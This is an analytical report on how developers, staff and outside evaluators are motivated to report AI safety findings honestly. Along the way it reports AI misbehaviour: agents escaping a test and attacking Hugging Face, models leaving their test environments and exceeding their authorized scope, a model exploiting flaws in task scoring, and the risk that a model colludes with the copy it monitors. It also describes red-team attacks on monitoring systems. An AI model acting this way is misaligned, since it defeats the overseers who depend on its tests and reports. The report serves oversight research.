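Developers also use their own models as evaluators. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 chances to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and relied largely on the older Opus 4.5 to grade its responses. Anthropic also used a language model to check whether its training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power. METR advised using several different models for important checks of this kind and having people verify their judgements, because a single model might consistently miss a problem or collude with the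 model it is checking.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. The trend may be informative if the raters make similar errors each month, but the level is less certain because Claude both did the work and judged who had led it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or low figure, since a high one would help promote its product but also suggest that the product may be dangerous.

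### Bad news that managers acted on, and bad news that they didn't

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Employees had found a problem, their findings reached decision-makers, and the company gave up a major product launch.

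The circumstances were unusual, though. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politicians and the press were watching the company closely, so another incident would have harmed it far more than usual. In terms of the earlier table, management had much less to gain from a release. The decision shows that an internal team's findings can stop a release, but not that they would in an ordinary year. In November, Inc. Russia reported that the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, and that OpenAI had not confirmed any link between a possible delay and the security incidents.

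Before the attack, two employees had emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

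Paying the two employees for honesty would not have helped here, because they had already told the truth. The executives needed a reason to act on it. OpenAI also had evidence beyond the emails. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

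The case shows that OpenAI's managers put a release date ahead of a specific concern about testing. Nobody can tell from it how often they ignore good advice, because people remember these warnings for the attack that followed, and newspapers rarely report warnings when nothing bad happens afterward.

In October OpenAI said that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack to its new monitoring systems, and that they had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. But the company chose the case and built the systems after it knew how the attack had happened, so the replay is weaker evidence than a secret test by outsiders would be.

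California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over an AI agent attack. He called the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested his allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had encountered the problem and that it had investigated the attack openly. The lawsuit could reveal what the company's evaluators reported and what their managers did about it.

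### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on making its models safe or keeping them in line with human intentions. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

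They describe different reasons for their dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.
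- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she once had access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. OpenAI denies this. It said in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

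According to later reporting, OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about the design of Astra. The design reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account in which the company's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, partly in messages set to disappear.

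Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. A company has good reason to protect its designs, but a dishonest one could use a rule about secrets to get rid of a critic. OpenAI has not published its evidence and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

The remaining colleagues respond to what they think could happen to them. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in shares that she will lose if the company dismisses her. If she thinks a frank conversation with an outside reviewer adds 5 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, her expected loss from the conversation is $100,000. That is as large as the stake in the running example. She faces this loss even if the dismissals were justified, as long as she can't tell what the three did wrong.

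Clear rules would reduce this problem without revealing anything about the three fired researchers. They asked for such rules in an open letter of 8 October, so that employees wouldn't have to guess what they may discuss with outside safety organizations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi calls the quality of those rules a key early test of whether the company can undo the damage. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

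Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the researchers had shared, why that justified dismissal and whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They also asked it to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They requested answers by 13 November but couldn't compel the company to give them. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

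### Protection for staff who report bad news

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects reports that the developer has broken its other rules, for example by misleading the public about such risks. The employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong.

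An employee who goes to court must first show that her report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. This high standard would help an employee whose employer gives only a vague explanation.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over her, or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators. The warnings that Korbak says he gave inside OpenAI might qualify if they met the law's other conditions, but his conversations with METR would not under this provision. Concerns about a rushed test might not qualify either, unless the employee could connect them to a catastrophic risk or a broken rule.

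Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update them monthly on the company's response, and inform directors of the reports at least quarterly. The last requirement is especially useful when a manager wants to release a model, because it gives the board a source of information that the manager doesn't control.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, deals with incentives more directly. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk include giving risk staff incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. They also include workers saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, workers using internal reporting channels, and the company not retaliating against those who take concerns about serious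 risks to the authorities.

The code doesn't say what such incentives would look like. It doesn't forbid launch bonuses or require evaluators to give up their shares, so a developer could claim to follow it while paying its evaluators the same way as its other staff. Regulators would learn more if the developer surveyed its evaluators about undue pressure, as Boeing did, and published the answers.

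The companies also have their own reporting channels. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic allows staff to report breaches of its safety framework anonymously. When METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had used Anthropic's channel to report sabotage risks, the company said it had received no such reports. This is only mildly reassuring. If the chance of a serious problem were 0.16, and an employee would report it 30 percent of the time, the absence of reports would lower that chance only to about 0.12.

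There is little public evidence that staff use the formal channels for their most serious concerns. The two OpenAI employees who were worried about monitoring sent emails to executives and later spoke to a newspaper. The three researchers published their letter on social media. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymized summary each year of the reports he receives from employees, starting in January 2027.

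## Outside evaluators working within AI developers

An AI developer's employees risk their jobs and shares if they report bad news. Outside evaluators usually have neither, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, publish their findings and return to test the next model.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with an employee's level of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Agreements followed in October and November. The reported terms affect honesty by determining who picks the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, who sets the questions and who controls publication. They don't include payment for accuracy.

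### What developers could block before

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A developer with this power can hire several evaluators and let only those with reassuring findings publish. This misleads readers in the same way as scoring a test several ways and reporting only the most reassuring score.

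METR had already negotiated better terms for a broader study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR gave them only a week's notice of a near-final draft. But each company could decide what information METR disclosed about it, and could leave the study silently at any point before approving that information.

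Readers learn very little when a developer leaves silently. If half of all developers join such a study, and 30 percent of those get bad findings and leave, there is only a 23 percent chance that a developer missing from the report left for that reason. If METR had named the participants at the start, readers would know which ones had left.

METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its experience shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer's goodwill even when it doesn't take the developer's money.

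### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new arrangements on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have the highest of three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
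|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly criticize a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and it can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. A fuller report by CNA says these categories are also off limits to METR's staff.

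The exception for architecture could matter a lot. The design of OpenAI's Astra is a trade secret, but it is also a safety problem because it reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. A person familiar with the developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this kind of overlap leads to disputes and redactions.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a new partnership on a small scale is sensible, but the prospect of these benefits gives SecureBio a reason to please the company whose work it is reviewing. A developer could avoid this by setting the conditions for moving to a higher tier in advance.

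An evaluator's right to criticize redactions gives the developer a reason to make them carefully. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they hid anything that affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found them reasonable on the whole. It also asked Anthropic to summarize some redacted evidence about how much Claude Opus 4 had improved on an earlier model, and Anthropic added details to the public version.

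A later case was harder for readers to judge. In November 2026 METR published the results of a months-long investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that work done by AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR said it had found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

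Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". So METR was able to publish a conclusion with awkward consequences for Anthropic, though a high estimate of acceleration is also good advertising for Anthropic's products. Readers cannot check part of the argument for themselves.

The reported terms don't give METR any power over what Anthropic does next, so it can't hold back a model or make Anthropic apply its own policy. Its findings matter only if a board, a regulator, customers or the public act on them.

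### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and records, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
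| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model and records from that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

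Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI and write two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check the stated reason without seeing the information.

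Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. If OpenAI declines, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

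How much a refusal reveals depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose a fifth of the statements Apollo wants to publish would embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI declines to attest to half of those and a tenth of the others. A refusal then raises the chance that a statement was embarrassing from 20 to 56 percent. If OpenAI declined half of all requests regardless of their content, a refusal would reveal nothing. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it asked for and how many it got.

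OpenAI's control over conversations may be a bigger problem. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. An engineer who wants to warn Apollo about her manager therefore has to let OpenAI know she is talking to outsiders. After the dismissals in October, many engineers would hesitate to do that.

### Who sets the questions

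An honest evaluator can still mislead the public if the developer chooses what to examine. Suppose a model could have a serious fault in any of ten areas, with an independent 5 percent chance in each. The chance of at least one fault is 40 percent. If an evaluator examines four areas at random, never misses a fault and finds none, the chance falls to 27 percent. But a developer that knows where the faults are can almost always pick four areas that have none, so a clean report on those areas leaves the chance at 40 percent.

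Apollo will test four claims that OpenAI would like to be true, including that training didn't reward subversion and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities, but for now only within a single training run. Restricted evaluations can still be useful. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards using malicious requests that OpenAI supplied, and found one method of attack that worked for every request.

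Developers also influence evaluators' methods. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own software for letting a model use tools. OpenAI says simpler software can make a model look weaker than it is. Following this advice would tend to uncover dangerous capabilities, so evaluators have little reason to refuse, provided they can add their own tests.

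The playbook also shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after finding that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. OpenAI rightly presents this as good practice, but two competent evaluators could disagree about which successes to count, and a developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose the one whose judgement it prefers.

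### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's account

Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

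Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR said that outside experimenters would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

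OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz calls the four organizations good picks and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

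The terms OpenAI has described support the critics on that narrow point, since ordinary employees aren't limited to a list of approved colleagues. The lack of Slack access also matters, because the clearest known warning before the Hugging Face attack was in internal emails. An assessor who sees only selected records and staff might never have learned of it.

Time is another constraint. The outside investigators of that attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months are a large improvement on those six days.

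Developers have good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a rival or a foreign government would have more reason to attack METR if its staff could see everything an Anthropic engineer sees.

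Narrow access can still produce solid findings. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and employees of METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A developer can't easily dispute a successful attack, but judging whether its culture discourages warnings depends on the kind of informal conversation that OpenAI restricts.

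### Written attestations

Even an evaluator working inside a developer can't inspect every training run, so some conclusions have to rest on what the developer says. METR makes those statements more precise with an "assurance checklist", in which it asks the developer to confirm in writing the specific facts its assessment depends on.

A developer might say that it takes care not to teach its models to hide their intentions, which nobody could prove false. If it instead states that no training run for a particular model rewarded or penalized the content of the model's written reasoning, a single training record could refute it. Staff also have to check whether the precise statement is true before making it. Anthropic corrected its claim about training pressure only after METR had asked for details.

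METR first used a checklist for GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results of its capability tests and monitoring weren't misleading. METR asked Anthropic to complete a similar checklist for the review of the sabotage report. In 2026, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. A developer that answers the same questions for each model can't easily skip a question without METR noticing.

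But people are unlikely to catch a false answer they never see. METR published the questions it put to Anthropic but not the answers. For GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato explained that METR had redacted some details and specific wording of the checklist, although no redaction affected its conclusions. An OpenAI engineer who knows the facts can't correct a wrong answer if she doesn't know the company gave it. Developers could easily fix this by showing their attestations to all technical staff, even if they keep them from the public.

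Lying in an attestation must also carry a penalty. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation. If one false statement in ten came to light, the expected fine would be $100,000. That might deter an engineer, but deterring the managers in the earlier example who stood to gain $15 million from a release would take a fine of $150 million.

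Having a named person sign the statement could change this, because a person has more to fear from a modest penalty than a large company does. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. An executive facing even a small chance of prison will want to know what the engineers found before signing. The executive may also refuse to sign anything precise, so the evaluator should write the statement rather than the developer.

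### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator who depends on a developer for future work has a stake even if nobody mentions it. Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a developer and expects the work to last another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, the report costs the firm $100,000 on average, as much as the internal team loses when a release doesn't go ahead.

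METR avoids this by not accepting payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to *METR*, its donation page on the fundraising site Every.org. It can afford this policy because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

Under this policy, METR still depends on developers and donors. Developers give METR free access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they charge for use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer refuses access to an unreleased model, METR can't buy it with donations. Donors can have preferences too, and reassuring results might disappoint some who give because they fear AI. METR has nevertheless agreed with several of Anthropic's conclusions that the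 risk was low.

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work for the company. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence. But if they reconsidered, a harsh report that made such a sale just 1 percentage point less likely would cost them $50 million on average.

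One way to reduce these stakes would be for developers to pay into a common fund, with fees based on their size. An independent body could use the fund to pay evaluators and assign them to companies. Evaluators would then lose nothing by writing a critical report, as long as the developers didn't control the fund. If they did, they might favour lenient evaluators in general, even though no single company could reward one. The new audit system in Gujarat combined a central fund with random assignment, and auditors there reported far more violations.

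Randomly assigning evaluators is harder in AI because few organizations can do the work, and they have different skills, so SecureBio, for example, can't replace Goodfire. A body that assigns evaluators would often have only one or two candidates, and a developer could still object that one was a security risk. The body would need the power to overrule weak objections.

A ban on owning shares in the developer is simpler, and it should also cover options and promises of a future purchase. It wouldn't address the hope of a job, though. An evaluator who expects to apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, so the rules could also require a waiting period before the developer may hire her. Since evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people, a waiting period might lead some of the best candidates to decline to become evaluators.

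### Duties to be audited

All these agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to renew one after a bad report. Altman's pledge, for instance, did not bind OpenAI to any particular terms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, does little to change this. It calls for internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A developer or auditor that gives a false account may suffer in public opinion, but breaking the accord is not in itself illegal. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so in its view a company can meet them with assessors it chose itself.

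Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo audits. A legal duty stops a developer from ending audits when it dislikes the results, but it doesn't make the auditor honest if the developer can still choose and pay him. Gujarat's old system required factories to hire auditors, and false reports were still common.

California's AB 1405, a bill from 2025, would require auditors of AI systems to enrol in a state register and create a way to report their misconduct. Developers would still choose their auditors, so they could search the register for a lenient one. But the prospect of losing income from auditing could discourage auditors from lying. If an auditor earns $200,000 a year more than she could elsewhere, losing that extra income permanently would cost her about $2 million at a discount rate of 10 percent, which is the penalty needed to deter a lie worth $100,000 when one lie in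 twenty is punished. This would work only if the state investigated complaints and removed dishonest auditors from the register.

The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to have independent outside evaluators test those models, in addition to testing by their own staff. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer picks the evaluators, and the code doesn't set a penalty for an evaluator who misreports.

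The law behind the code, the EU's AI Act, is stricter. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, catching one false answer in 40 would be enough to offset a gain of $15 million from a release.
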